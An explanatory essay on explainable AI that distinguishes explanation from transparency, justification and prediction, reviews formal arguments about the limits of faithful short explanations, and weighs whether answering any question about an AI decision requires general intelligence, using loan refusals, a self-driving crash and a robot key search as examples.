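# Whether Explaining AI Decisions Requires General Intelligence, and What Narrower Explanations Can Do

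## What counts as an explanation of an AI decision

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the branch of AI research that seeks to help people understand why an AI system produced a given output. People most want that understanding when the output determines something important for a person, such as a diagnosis, a prison sentence or a loan. Many of the systems that now make or advise on such decisions learned their behaviour from data, and their engineers often cannot explain in ordinary terms why two cases had different results. Researchers have developed many techniques for explaining these systems, and several European Union laws include some form of a right to explanation.

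Some researchers hold that a machine able to explain any of its decisions to anyone would need general intelligence, roughly the all-round competence of a human being. Others reply that engineers can build useful explanations for one task or sector, such as credit or medicine, without solving the general problem. The disagreement is partly about machines, but a good deal of it arises because writers use the word "explanation" for different things.

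A refused loan can show the differences. A woman asks a bank why it turned down her application. The bank used a program that took in her income, debts, payment history and some other facts about her, and returned a refusal.

### Explanation, transparency, justification and prediction

Her question calls for an explanation, meaning an answer that tells a person (the explainee) why or how a system produced an output, in a form that person can understand. This is close to the definition in Tim Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a survey of how people explain things to each other, based on a review of more than 250 social science publications. *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues, 2017) adds that an explanation should let an observer work out how far a particular input influenced the output. This means answering at least one of three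 questions: What were the main factors? Would changing a certain factor have changed the decision? Why did a similar applicant get the loan when this one did not?

The bank might instead offer her transparency, meaning access to the system's code and its weights, the numbers set in training that determine how it turns inputs into outputs. She would have the whole system but probably understand none of it. The Court of Justice of the European Union considered a similar case, in which an Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated assessment found the customer's credit standing insufficient. According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), merely handing over an algorithm is not a sufficiently concise and intelligible explanation. It could be appropriate, however, to tell the customer how far different personal data would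 have changed the result. *Explaining Credit Scores*, a commentary on the ruling, interprets it to mean that even a detailed step-by-step description of the procedure is not enough.

A decision can also be explained without making the system transparent. Doshi-Velez and colleagues give the example of a legal question about whether race played a part in a loan decision. Someone can resubmit the same application with only the race changed and see whether the decision changes. This doesn't require inspecting the program, so the lender keeps its trade secrets. Similarly, people explain their own decisions without knowing how signals travelled through their neurons.

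A justification gives grounds for thinking that the output was right. The bank might tell the applicant that people with debts like hers often fail to repay. That could be an excellent reason to refuse her even if the program actually refused her because of her postcode. Freiesleben and König (2023), in *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!*, distinguish justifications, which are good reasons for a decision, from explanations, which are the actual reasons. The two coincide when the actual reasons are good ones. Some writers use "justification" more broadly. In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026), it covers the defence of using a model at all, for everyone subject to its decisions, and the evidence for the model's reliability is its overall track record. Even if a bank proved that its model predicts defaults better than any loan officer, the applicant would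 still not know why she was refused.

Lawyers still have reason to care about justification. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, argues that the legal right to an explanation should include it. People expect a judge to give the facts, the relevant provisions and a chain of argument they can contest, not a report of neurons firing or stray thoughts. Górski thinks a bank owes its customers much the same. Source code, weights and training data would give them nothing to act on. This seems right about what customers can use, but a justification alone would never reveal that the program had counted a customer's age against her. It therefore cannot replace an explanation when the concern is that the real reasons were improper.

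Finally, prediction is related to explanation but distinct from it. A clerk who has watched a thousand refusals may be able to predict the next one without knowing what causes them. But people look for explanations partly in order to predict. If the bank tells the applicant that her income decided the outcome, and her income then rises, she will reasonably expect a different answer. Whether she can predict the system's decisions is therefore a sensible test of whether an explanation has taught her anything, though a person can pass that test without an explanation.

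### Finding the causes and telling someone

Explaining a decision takes two steps. A person or program has to find out which facts led to the refusal, and then someone has to convey them to a particular person to fill a gap in what that person knows. Miller takes this division from the psychologist Denis Hilton, and *Levels of Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Human-Aligned Conversational Explanations* (Dazeley, Vamplew and colleagues, 2021) also builds on it.

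Miller complains that much of the research in the field stops once it has identified the causes of a decision. He thinks this is often the easier part, since anyone with access to the model can examine it. Displaying a causal chain leaves people to work out the explanation themselves, and he does not think a lay user of most AI models could do that.

Suppose an analysis of the refusal finds fourteen inputs that contributed to it, some counting for the applicant and some against. The bank's own engineer may want all fourteen, to look for faults. The applicant wants to know what she could change, and a regulator wants to know whether age was among them. Each needs a different explanation of the same causes. Choosing a good one requires knowing what the person asking already knows and what she is trying to do. Miller concludes that a system that explains decisions needs at least a simple model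 of the person receiving the explanation, beginning with a record of what it has already told her.

### What people want when they ask why

Miller's survey is best known for three findings about human explanation. The most important is that explanations are contrastive. People usually ask why one thing happened rather than another, and they often leave the alternative unsaid. Miller's example is "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" "Because she was hot" is a good answer if the person asking expected her to leave the door shut, but it is useless if they wondered why she did not turn on the air conditioning instead, because being hot explains either action.

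The loan applicant's "why" is ambiguous in the same way. She may be asking why the bank refused her rather than approved her, why it refused her but lent to her neighbour, or why it refused her now when it lent to her last year. Her debts might explain the first, her neighbour's longer payment history the second, and a payment she missed in March the third.

A why-question is easier to answer when it asks why one thing happened rather than another. The philosopher Peter Lipton argued that an explainer who knows this contrast need only cite what differs between the two cases, while a full answer to a bare "why?" would have to list every cause. But the explainer may have to guess which contrast the person asking has in mind. Not all philosophers accept that every why-question implies a contrast. Some hold that a person asking out of curiosity may want the full explanation.

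People also select only some of an event's causes when they explain it. Hilton mapped the causes in a story of a fatal car crash, only a few paragraphs long, and counted over 20 events and 30 causes. The story comes from an experiment in which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to complete a sentence beginning "if only". Participants who had read that the driver took an unusual route home tended to change the route, and those who had read that he left work early tended to change the time. People pick out what was abnormal. They blame the loss of the space shuttle Challenger on faulty seals and leave out the oxygen in the air, though the explosion needed both. They also prefer causes to statistics. A student who asks why she got 50% in an exam will not be satisfied to hear that most students got about 50%, and an applicant is unlikely to be satisfied to hear that the bank refuses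 most people in her income bracket.

The remaining finding is that explanation is social and follows the rules of conversation, which require speakers to be truthful and relevant and to say no more than the listener needs. In one experiment, participants read a police report about a boy, George, who had assaulted someone after a school fight, and then explained the assault to a partner. Some believed their partner already knew about George's character, and others believed their partner knew the circumstances of the fight. Both groups cited the causes they thought their partner did not know. Surplus information can weaken the effect of relevant information. In another study, people predicted a student's grades from his weekly hours of study, and their predictions became less extreme when the researchers added irrelevant facts about him.

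Shorter explanations are not always better. When researchers varied the explanations that came with song recommendations, listeners understood the recommender most accurately when the explanations were both correct and complete, though this took them more effort. Correct but incomplete explanations were the least popular. A larger limitation is that most of Miller's evidence concerns people explaining human conduct and everyday events to other people. He expects it to apply to machines because people attribute human-like traits to them, which is plausible but still an inference.

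### Faithful and plausible, local and global

Explainers select what to include, and they can select badly or dishonestly. An explainer who mainly wants to be trusted may do better with a convincing story than with the true one. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes two standards for explanations. An explanation is faithful if it matches how the system produced the output, and plausible if the person receiving it finds it convincing. A letter that attributes the decision to the applicant's debts, when the program reacted to her postcode, is plausible but unfaithful. A printout of several hundred weighted terms may be faithful without convincing anyone.

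Jacovi and Goldberg consider plausible but unfaithful explanations potentially the worst case, for instance when a judge relies on one in assessing whether a defendant will reoffend. They also show that such explanations can pass a test of usefulness. For example, a tool meant to highlight the words a text-reading model relied on might instead highlight random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation and would make better decisions, even though every highlight was false. Asking people whether an explanation looks faithful does not help either, since anyone who could tell would already understand the model.

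Doshi-Velez and colleagues propose treating the explanation as a small rule that makes its own predictions, altering the application slightly in various ways, and counting how often the rule and the real system agree. This is practical, and it shows in which cases the explanation fails. But the rule can match the system's outputs without matching its reasons. Two lending programs might refuse exactly the same people, one by looking at income and the other by looking at postcodes where incomes are low. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still treats validating faithfulness as an open problem, with different tests resting on different assumptions. The problem is especially pressing for language models, whose explanations can be fluent, persuasive and wrong.

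Jacovi and Goldberg argue that strict faithfulness is a poor target because an explanation loses information when it simplifies, so it will depart somewhere from the process it describes. They would rather ask whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given task or range of inputs.

Explanations differ in range as well as accuracy. A local explanation covers one decision, such as a particular refusal, while a global explanation covers how the model behaves across all cases. The two can give different answers. In Górski's example, a model may give income half the weight overall, even though credit history decided the outcome in one particular case. European lawyers have disagreed about which kind a person can demand. In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, an Advocate General, who advises the Court of Justice, thought that people should get both. An Amsterdam appeal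 court required only the overall weights. An applicant can do little with overall weights, though someone auditing the bank for discrimination would want them.

### From recited rules to learned weights

The first AI systems to explain themselves were expert systems, the leading commercial and medical AI programs of the 1970s and 1980s. Explanation was easy for them because they followed rules that people had written by hand. MYCIN, a research program for diagnosing blood infections, let a doctor type WHY to see the rule it was applying, and type WHY again to move a step up the chain of reasoning. Its builders Scott, Clancey and colleagues argued in *Methods for Generating Explanations* that both experts and laypeople would more readily accept a program that could explain its actions.

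Reciting rules had limits even then. When researchers built a teaching program, GUIDON, on top of MYCIN's explanation facility, they were surprised by how little the facility helped students. It recited the rules faithfully but did not tell students what they needed to know or why they should believe the rules. According to *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a review of this literature, William Swartout's XPLAIN (1983) was one of the first systems to separate explaining a recommendation from justifying it with background knowledge.

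MYCIN explained its decisions by reciting its rules, but a neural network learns from examples by adjusting its weights and has no hand-written rules to recite. *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* (2020) cites a warning from 1993 that nobody would use neural networks in critical applications without being convinced of their reliability. It dates the revival of explanation research to 2016, when networks with many layers had come into wide use. DARPA, the American defence research agency, put 75 million dollars into twelve research programmes on the subject, according to Dazeley and colleagues. Language models can now answer "why?" in plain English, as MYCIN did, but there is no guarantee that they actually used the reasoning they give, whereas MYCIN gave a rule it had used.

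### Three questions to keep apart

General intelligence is the ability to reason and learn competently across most domains, including ones for which nobody designed the system. A task is AI-complete if only a system with general intelligence could do it. Fanya Montalvo coined the label by analogy with the NP-complete problems of computer science, a family in which a fast method for any one problem would yield a fast method for all of them. The analogy is loose, because computer scientists have proved that particular problems are NP-complete, whereas calling a task AI-complete is usually a hunch. Machine translation was once a standard example, and language models now translate. This could mean that the label was wrong or that the models are more general than their predecessors, and the definition does not settle which.

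With these terms it is possible to separate three questions that discussions of explainable AI tend to run together.

- Is a complete account possible? A complete account is a description from which someone could reproduce the system's whole behaviour. Code and weights already provide one for a computer, so the live issue is whether such an account can also be simple enough for a person to understand.
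- Does open-ended explanation need general intelligence? Open-ended explanation is the ability to answer any reasonable question about any decision, for any explainee, whether she is the applicant, her lawyer or the bank's engineer.
- Do partial explanations suffice? A partial explanation answers one kind of question about a decision and leaves the rest of the process undescribed. Whether it suffices depends on who is asking and what she means to do with the answer.

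Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. People cannot give a complete account of their own brains, yet they can answer a wide range of questions about their decisions. An applicant who is truthfully told that she would have got the loan with one fewer missed payment may have all she needs, even if no machine could answer every question she might have asked.

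## Why a complete and understandable account of a complex system is out of reach

On its strongest reading, "full explainability" means a complete account that a person can also understand, which is far more ambitious than one true sentence about a missed payment.

Code and weights are a complete account of a language model, but they are too large for a person to take in. Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, estimate that a person reading English day and night would take in about 4 billion bits a year. A language model with 7 billion weights is small by current standards, but at 8 bits per weight it contains 56 billion bits, which would take fourteen years to read. Nobody could memorise it either, since the record for reciting pi is 70,000 digits, or at most 233,000 bits.

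Several researchers have tried to prove that a much shorter account must leave something out. Their proofs contain real results, but these are narrower than the conclusions the researchers draw.

### The argument from compression

Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, makes two claims about intelligent systems. The first, unexplainability, is that certain decisions have no explanation that is both 100% accurate and comprehensible. The second, incomprehensibility, is that no human could completely understand any fully accurate explanation of certain decisions. Here Yampolskiy emphasizes the listener's limits, as when a parent tells a five-year-old where babies come from. He is mainly concerned with superintelligent systems and accepts that a program for playing noughts and crosses is entirely explainable.

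Yampolskiy's main example is a neural network that uses a hundred facts about a mortgage applicant to approve or refuse the loan. A list of all hundred facts and all the network's weights would be of little use to the applicant. The system could instead give the one or two facts that mattered most, but the others also contributed, and a model that used only the top two might have decided differently. He concludes that the short explanation is inaccurate.

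This argument treats omissions as errors. Suppose a simpler model adds up points for 100 facts about each applicant and approves anyone who reaches 600. One applicant's debts and missed payments lower her score so much that even a perfect record on the other 98 facts would bring her only to 550. Those two facts are enough to refuse her, so an explanation that names only them is short and entirely accurate. Another applicant misses the threshold by two points because of a hundred small deductions, and no short list of facts can explain that refusal. Whether a short explanation loses anything important therefore depends on the decision.

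In his general argument, Yampolskiy compares explanation to lossless compression, which shrinks a file so that a computer can recover the original exactly. A useful explanation has to be simpler than the model but keep everything relevant to the decision. Any combination of data and model can be written as a number, and a counting argument proves that some numbers cannot be compressed. There are eight strings of three bits but only seven shorter strings, counting the empty one, so no method can give each of the eight its own shorter code. The same is true at every length. Yampolskiy also argues that an AI that restricted itself to decisions it could explain would make worse decisions.

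The counting argument is correct, and most strings hardly compress at all. Fewer than one in 500 can be shortened by ten bits or more. But trained models are not a random sample of all possible strings. English text compresses well because it has patterns, even though most strings of letters don't. Training also depends on patterns, so trained models are probably compressible to some degree. *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?* (Sarkar, 2022) mentions one reason to think so, the "lottery ticket" hypothesis that a large network probably contains a much smaller one that could match it if trained alone. Nobody knows how far such compression could go, and the counting argument can't settle this because it doesn't show that any particular decision by a trained model resists compression.

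### A trade-off between performance and length

Suzuki and Wang argue, more precisely, that four conditions cannot all hold: the AI works in a complex environment, it performs well, people can interpret its explanation, and the explanation is completely faithful. Because interpretability is hard to define, they instead require the explanation to be short, which is necessary for interpretability. A long explanation might still be easy to follow if it were repetitive, but then a short one would exist too, in the way that a one-line program can write "01" a million times.

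Their theorem concerns an input x, such as a question, and an answer y. It relates three quantities:

- Log perplexity, −log₂ Q(y|x), measures performance. Q(y|x) is the probability that the model gives the answer y. If that probability is 1/8, the log perplexity is 3 bits, and if it is 1, the log perplexity is zero. Lower is better when y is the correct answer.
- The length of the explanation in bits is L·|e|, where |e| is the number of characters and L is the number of bits per character, which is 7 for basic English text. The explanation counts as completely faithful if a fixed program could use it to calculate, to any precision, the model's probability for every possible answer to x.
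- Conditional Kolmogorov complexity, C(y|x), is the length of the shortest program that outputs y when given x. It is low when a simple rule leads from the question to the answer.

For every model, question and answer, the theorem states that

−log₂ Q(y|x) + L·|e| + 2 log₂(L·|e| + 1) ≥ C(y|x) + c

where c is a constant that does not depend on the model, the question or the answer. Averaging over the questions and correct answers in the environment gives the main result. Expected log perplexity plus the expected length of a faithful explanation cannot fall below expected conditional Kolmogorov complexity, up to small terms.

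The proof relies on the fact that anyone who has a faithful explanation can calculate the model's probability for each answer. They can then assign each answer a code, with shorter codes for more probable answers, so that the code for the correct answer has about as many bits as its log perplexity. The explanation, this code and a fixed decoding program together form a program that outputs the correct answer. By definition, no such program can be shorter than C(y|x). The logarithmic term accounts for the bits needed to mark where the explanation ends and the code begins.

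If the model performs well, the code is short, so the explanation must supply most of the remaining bits. If the answer is complex enough, that will be too many bits for anyone to read.

### How long the explanation has to be

Suzuki and Wang do not estimate C(y|x) for any real system, and they see little hope of computing it in practice. But a program can always output an answer by containing it word for word, so C(y|x) can exceed the answer's own length only by a constant. A 500-word answer has about 2,800 characters including spaces, or 19,600 bits. The theorem therefore cannot require a faithful explanation much longer than another 500 words, which takes about two minutes to read at the speed Suzuki and Wang use, 238 words a minute.

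The requirement will usually be even lower. If the shortest program for the answer has 6,000 bits and the model's log perplexity is 2,000 bits, the explanation needs about 4,000 bits, or roughly 100 words. The constant c reduces this further because it is negative, to account for the lengths of the decoder and the program that interprets the explanation. An interpreter with a lot of background knowledge is a long program, so the constant could cancel the whole requirement for an ordinary answer. A loan decision is a single bit, yes or no, so the theorem sets practically no minimum length for its explanation.

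So a person could read an explanation of the minimum length the theorem guarantees, at least when the model's output is text of ordinary length. But a faithful explanation that short may not exist, because the model's probabilities for all possible answers could be far more complicated than the one correct answer. The theorem can also guarantee a higher minimum for larger outputs. An uncompressed image of a million pixels has about 24 million bits, which would take roughly two days of non-stop reading. Suzuki and Wang note that counting the model's internal states as part of its output would allow a still higher minimum. But the figure of fourteen years of reading comes from the size of the weights, and the theorem does not show that every faithful explanation must be as long as the weights.

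The theorem matters most when the correct answer is fixed but has no pattern. Suzuki and Wang give the example of an environment whose only correct answer is a long incompressible string. A model that reliably gives this answer must somehow contain it, and so must a faithful explanation of the model. Reciting a page of random digits from memory would be such a case. If the correct output were a fresh series of coin tosses each time, the model's log perplexity would account for all the complexity, and the explanation could be very short.

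Kolmogorov complexity also ignores how long a program takes to run. The best move in a chess position has low complexity because a short program could find it by searching every possible continuation, even though the search would take far too long to finish. By this measure, the program is a short and complete explanation of perfect chess, but it would be useless to a player. Suzuki and Wang leave computing time to future work, but it is surely one of the main reasons people find AI decisions hard to follow.

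Suzuki and Wang also prove a result that is more favourable to explanation. A model can perform almost optimally even though its complete explanation is far shorter than any description of the environment. In their construction, the environment follows a simple rule, except that one obscure outcome is very slightly more likely than the rule implies. A model that ignores this exception loses almost no accuracy. The example is artificial, but it shows that giving up a little accuracy can sometimes make a model much simpler.

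### What a simpler description loses

A proof about single answers is of little relevance to a bank that gives only yes-or-no answers. Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, considers the whole model instead. Rao defines an explanation as an interpretable function that approximates the model, and uses Kolmogorov complexity to measure how simple the explanation is. A perfect explanation is exactly as complex as the model, almost by definition, because a function that agrees with the model on every input is the same function. Any significantly simpler explanation must therefore disagree with the model on at least one input.

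Rao's general bound concerns an explanation's worst-case error, not how often the explanation is wrong. For a yes-or-no decision, that error is as large as it can be once the explanation gives a different answer from the model for a single applicant. An account of a lending model that was wrong about one applicant in a billion would therefore have the maximum worst-case error, even though an auditor would be very satisfied with it.

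Rao nevertheless uses it to support a trilemma for regulators, in which no framework can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that humans can interpret, and negligible error. The proof assumes that the error becomes significant as the model's complexity outgrows what people can grasp, but the bound does not depend on that gap. The trilemma therefore holds if "negligible" means zero, but Rao has not proved it if "negligible" means that mistakes are rare.

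Rao's result about average error applies to functions chosen at random. For almost all of them, Rao's method shows that any explanation shorter than about a sixth of the full table of outputs will be wrong on at least a quarter of inputs. Rao claims the same for any explanation even slightly shorter than the full table, but this is too strong, because an explanation that listed three quarters of the table and guessed the rest would be wrong on only about an eighth of inputs. Random functions also have no patterns for a model to learn, so they are a poor guide to models that have learned something.

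Rao's other results suggest where simplification is likely to work. Dividing each of the mortgage model's hundred inputs into ten bands gives 10¹⁰⁰ combinations, so a general account could need an enormous number of entries. But real applicants occupy only a small part of that space. In Rao's example, data with 1,000 inputs may lie close to a surface of only 10 dimensions, and the complexity of a good explanation then grows with an exponent of 10 instead of 1,000. An explanation of one decision can be even simpler, because a single number describes the model's output well enough if that output barely changes among very similar applicants. Rao claims a comparable simplification for wider groups of applicants, but the proof leaves out the information needed to record how the output varies among them.

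Rao is right that a law demanding "full explainability" without an acceptable level of error would be impossible for complex models to satisfy, but it is less clear that any law demands this. Rao's example, the EU's AI Act, requires only "sufficient transparency" for users to interpret a high-risk system's output. In the mobile contract case, the Court of Justice wanted a concise and intelligible explanation, not the whole algorithm.

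### The race with model size

Sarkar reaches a similar conclusion without a theorem. Explanations compress what happens inside a model, and they can contain only so much information before they overwhelm the user. Because models keep growing, explanations have to leave out more and more. Sarkar concludes that explanations may never catch up with the complexity of models.

Sarkar finds this limit less troubling than it sounds. An employee can explain being late by saying that the bus was cancelled, and physicists can describe how fluids flow without following each particle. Many uses of AI are also too mundane to need an explanation.

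The comparison with fluids casts some doubt on the idea that explanations must fall behind as models grow. If weights are the wrong level of detail, adding more of them does not automatically make an explanation worse. A bank could replace its model with one a hundred times larger and still refuse the applicant because of her missed payments. A summary of the weights must fall behind as their number grows, but an account of the reasons for a decision falls behind only if those reasons become more complicated. They may well do so, since a larger model can pick up subtler patterns, but the number of weights does not measure how complicated the reasons are.

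### Checking an answer and understanding it

Yampolskiy also holds that an ideal explanation of a decision is a proof that the decision was correct. A chess program might explain a queen sacrifice by proving that it forces checkmate in 12 moves. Some proofs are too long or complex for any person to follow, so on this view some explanations are too.

A mathematical discovery made with AI in 2026 is a good test of this idea. The Jacobian conjecture concerns maps that use polynomial formulas, such as x²y + 3z, to turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length. A map's Jacobian determinant describes how it stretches space near each point. If the determinant is a non-zero constant, the map is locally reversible, meaning no two nearby inputs give the same output. The conjecture was that such a map must be reversible everywhere, by another polynomial map.

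The Jacobian conjecture is false. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced on social media a counterexample he had found with the company's language model Fable 5, according to Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’*. To check that a map is a counterexample, one calculates its Jacobian determinant and then shows that two different inputs give the same output. A reader can do this by running the short code in Quantum Calculus' *Jacobian conjecture solution*. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, verified the map with the proof-checking program Isabelle on 20 July, the day of the announcement.

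A proof of correctness is not an ideal explanation, and this one left more to explain. The next day, the mathematician Terence Tao published *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) on the blog What's new, and others also looked for reasons. In *Jacobian Conjecture*, Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen found that some simple properties explain which terms appear in the formulas. They could not explain the numbers in front of those terms, and describe this as an open problem. Mathematicians thus had a complete proof that the answer was right but only part of an explanation of why it took that form.

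A proof that an output is correct justifies the output but need not show how the system produced it. A chess program may sacrifice its queen because its training led it to score such positions highly, without ever calculating that the sacrifice leads to checkmate. And even if the proof that a move was best is too long for anyone to read, there may be a short and faithful explanation of why the program chose it. Long proofs are therefore weak evidence that decisions can't be explained.

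The same confusion affects Yampolskiy's appeal to the logician Kurt Gödel, who proved that some true statements about whole numbers cannot be proved within a given system of axioms. Yampolskiy pairs decisions with mathematical conjectures and explanations with proofs, and infers that some decisions have no explanation. But any decision a computer has made results from a finite calculation, and repeating the steps proves that the program produced it. Gödel's theorem could matter only to whether the decision was right. Yampolskiy also says that the pairing need not preserve the meaning of the decisions, so it is hard to see what it could show about them.

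### Why more intelligence would not help

The sound parts of these proofs apply to every explainer. Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest possible program, whoever or whatever writes it. A brilliant explainer might find a shorter description than a dull one, but neither could go below that minimum or produce a simpler function that matches Rao's model on every input. Yampolskiy accepts that his own argument also applies to every explainer. He thinks a superintelligent system would be unable to explain some of its decisions accurately and efficiently, even to another AI.

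This makes the proofs poor evidence that explaining AI requires general intelligence. If a task is impossible for everyone, a more intelligent machine cannot do it either. People have general intelligence, yet they cannot give a complete account of how they recognise a face. Anyone who thinks explanation needs general intelligence has to argue from something else, such as the range of questions people might ask.

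Intelligence could help an explainer choose what to leave out, and a more capable listener could take in more, but the explanation would still be partial. Suzuki and Wang recommend that researchers give up complete faithfulness and explain only the parts of an AI's behaviour that matter for the application.

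## The argument that open-ended explanation needs general intelligence

A better argument starts from what an explainer would have to know to answer any question a person might reasonably ask. Various writers have defended parts of it, and together these parts form four premises and a conclusion.

1. An explanation must answer the question that this particular explainee has.
2. Across all the uses of AI, such questions have no fixed list.
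3. Choosing the relevant causes, and the words for them, takes knowledge of the world and a model of the explainee.
4. Having both of these across all domains amounts to general intelligence.

If all four are true, a system capable of open-ended explanation needs general intelligence.

### The route planner

An early version of the argument comes from a 2012 dispute about how to build advanced AI safely. Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell, a charity evaluator, had suggested that AI could be a tool that shows people plans instead of an agent that carries them out. His model was Google Maps, which calculates and displays a route but leaves the driver to decide. He sketched the general version as a short program that scores every possible action and reports the best one. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2012), in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, answered that the reporting step contained a hard problem. Deep Blue,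 IBM's chess computer, could recommend a pawn move. If the player asked why, the full answer would be a tree of billions of possible continuations, ending in positions that the program had scored by formula.

Karnofsky replied in the comments that ordinary software developers had dealt with such problems many times. He could make no sense of a dump of Google Maps' calculations, but the line on the map shows him where the route goes and roughly why it makes sense. The commenter JGWeissman then pointed out that human designers had done the hard part, which was working out that drivers would want to see a line on a map, and that they had done it for a single, simple subject. Nobody can do this in advance for a system that solves problems in any domain, because nobody knows whether the next answer will be a route, a drug or a tax reform. The system itself would have to work out that a map is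 useful to show in one case, and find something equally useful for the next.

JGWeissman thought the gap in difficulty between drawing a route and doing this was as large as the gap between finding a route and general planning. That is a guess, but the example does show that Google Maps can give good explanations without its own model of drivers, because its designers knew about drivers.

*Tools versus agents*, a post on the same proposal, gives the example of an efficient plan that consists of running an algorithm, funding a laboratory and emailing a politician. The plan's purpose would not be obvious from these steps, so anyone comparing it with other plans would depend on the AI's skill at summarising the plans.

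### Fitting the explanation to the person

If an explanation is an answer to someone's question, the premise that it must answer the explainee's own question is nearly true by definition. *Providing personalized Explanations* (2023) offers a formal version, in which an explanation is a tree that connects hypotheses to a conclusion through deductive steps. The listener understands it if and only if she can justify every hypothesis and step in it. She learns nothing if she was already aware of the whole explanation, so a useful one must be new to her as a whole but consist of parts she can already justify, and different people can justify different parts.

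Suppose the bank tells the loan applicant that her debts are too high for her income. An accountant would understand this at once, but an applicant who does not know that the bank counts her unused credit limit as debt would think it was false unless the bank explained that first.

This standard is arguably too strict. Patients accept explanations from doctors even though they take some steps on trust, and a standard letter can answer the same question for thousands of people. But the letter works only because its writer anticipated the question, so it does not help an applicant with a different one. It is therefore safer to assume only that an explanation has to fit the question, not that it has to fit the individual in every detail. The argument still works with this weaker premise, though the explainer needs to know less about each person.

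### Whether the questions have a fixed list

Dazeley and colleagues illustrate the range of possible questions with a crash in which a self-driving Uber car, with a human supervisor, hit and killed a pedestrian who was crossing the road with a bicycle. They think such a car should be able to explain its behaviour to its user, insurers, the authorities and the public, without experts having to search its log files. They propose five levels of explanation, adapted from research on the intentions behind animal behaviour.

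| Level | What the explanation covers | A possible answer about the crash |
|---|---|---|
| Reactive | The system's response to its immediate inputs | The car did not recognise a person pushing a bicycle |
| Disposition | The goals, beliefs or memories behind that response | The car was staying in the right lane because its exit was near |
| Social | The system's model of what others intend | The car predicted that the person would give way |
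| Cultural | The system's model of what others expect it to do | The car had right of way and predicted that the person would expect it to continue |
| Reflective | How the system produced or chose its explanation | How the car arrived at the prediction that the person would give way |

Most existing methods cover only the reactive level, for example by highlighting the part of a photograph that most affected its classification. Dazeley and colleagues use the name Broad-XAI for research that combines explanations from several components and levels.

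The table can also support an objection. If five levels cover everything from sensor readings to social customs, perhaps people's questions fall into a few types. Doshi-Velez and colleagues listed three questions, about the main factors, the effect of a change and the difference between similar cases. These already cover much of what a refused applicant might want to know. Engineers could then write one method for each type and would not need a generally intelligent explainer.

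However, a short list of question types can cover an unlimited number of questions. "Would the decision have been different if X had been different?" is a single type, but X could be anything. If X is the applicant's income, a program can change that input and run the model again. If she asks whether the bank would have lent to her had she not spent a year caring for her father, the model has no input for that. Someone has to know that a year of unpaid care lowers a person's income and may lead to missed payments, and then translate the question into changes to the model's inputs.

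The crash also shows how easily a list of answers can omit important facts. According to the investigators' preliminary findings, which Dazeley and colleagues cite, the car detected the pedestrian six seconds before the impact. With 1.3 seconds left, its software determined that it needed to brake hard, but emergency braking was left off to reduce the risk of erratic driving. None of the proposed answers includes this. Dazeley and colleagues allow that a fault or a setting may cause such a crash, but the obvious next question is why anyone chose that setting. Answering it would require knowing about a company's engineering decisions as well as what the car detected.

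So it is reasonable to think that no fixed list covers the questions that arise across all uses of AI. This is much less obvious within a single use, where the inputs, the law and the audience stay roughly the same. The case for sector-specific explanations depends on this difference.

The range of questions also depends on the system. Dazeley and colleagues point out that an image classifier has no motives to explain. An AI agent that writes code, books travel and negotiates prices could face questions about its goals in each activity and about what it expected other people to do. Open-ended explanation is therefore most needed for systems that are already fairly general, which are also the closest to meeting a requirement for general intelligence.

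### What an explainer has to know

In *Explaining Explaining* (2024), Nirenburg, McShane and colleagues argue that a system must understand what it is doing before it can truly explain it. They think systems based on machine learning cannot do this, and that researchers in explainable AI have avoided the problem by redefining "explanation" to include rationales that may not be a system's actual reasons. They propose a hybrid system that reasons with an explicit store of knowledge, with concepts and causal relations that people can read, and uses machine learning for things users do not need explained, such as how a robot moves.

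In their demonstration, a man named Danny asks a simulated ground robot to find his lost keys in his apartment. The robot translates the request into a formal language with unambiguous concepts and selects a plan for finding lost objects. The plan requires the robot to know what kind of object it is looking for, what the object looks like and where it was last seen. The robot knows only the first, so it asks Danny for the other two. It then searches the apartment with a drone. When it finds the keys, it words its report differently for each listener. The robots use compass directions, so "north of the couch" suits the drone, but most people would prefer "behind the couch". Throughout the search, on-screen panels show how the robots have interpreted their inputs, what is on their agendas and how they are reasoning.

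This is a small but real example of choosing words to suit a listener. It supports the claim that explaining takes knowledge, but not the claim that the knowledge must be general. The robot needed to know about apartments, lost objects and two kinds of listener, and its designers had supplied all of this, including the zones to search. The panels also leave out whatever machine learning controls, such as how the robots move and how they search a space. Nirenburg and colleagues then assert that generative AI will always be unexplainable, but they give little argument for this.

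Nirenburg and colleagues are more cautious about explaining things to patients. A doctor might tell a tired patient that she has an iron deficiency, or that she would be less tired if she had not stopped taking her supplement. The doctor could also promise her more energy if she takes it regularly, or mention that most people find it easier to remember their medicine first thing in the morning. The best choice depends on how much she knows about health, how interested she is in the details and what state she is in. Nirenburg and colleagues call working this out "mindreading" and consider it difficult, but they expect simplified solutions to be useful, partly because longer explanations are not necessarily better. A rough model of the person receiving the explanation may therefore be enough for many purposes.

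Conversation can make up for some of what the explainer does not know about the person asking, because her questions help select which causes it explains. In the process that Dazeley and colleagues propose, the car would first check a question about the crash for false assumptions. Someone who asks why the car did not give way to the pedestrian assumes that it had detected one. If it had not, the car should explain that immediately. Otherwise it would start with the highest relevant level, such as its prediction that the pedestrian would expect it to continue. It would then move down to more specific causes as the person asked further questions, until she was satisfied or gave up.

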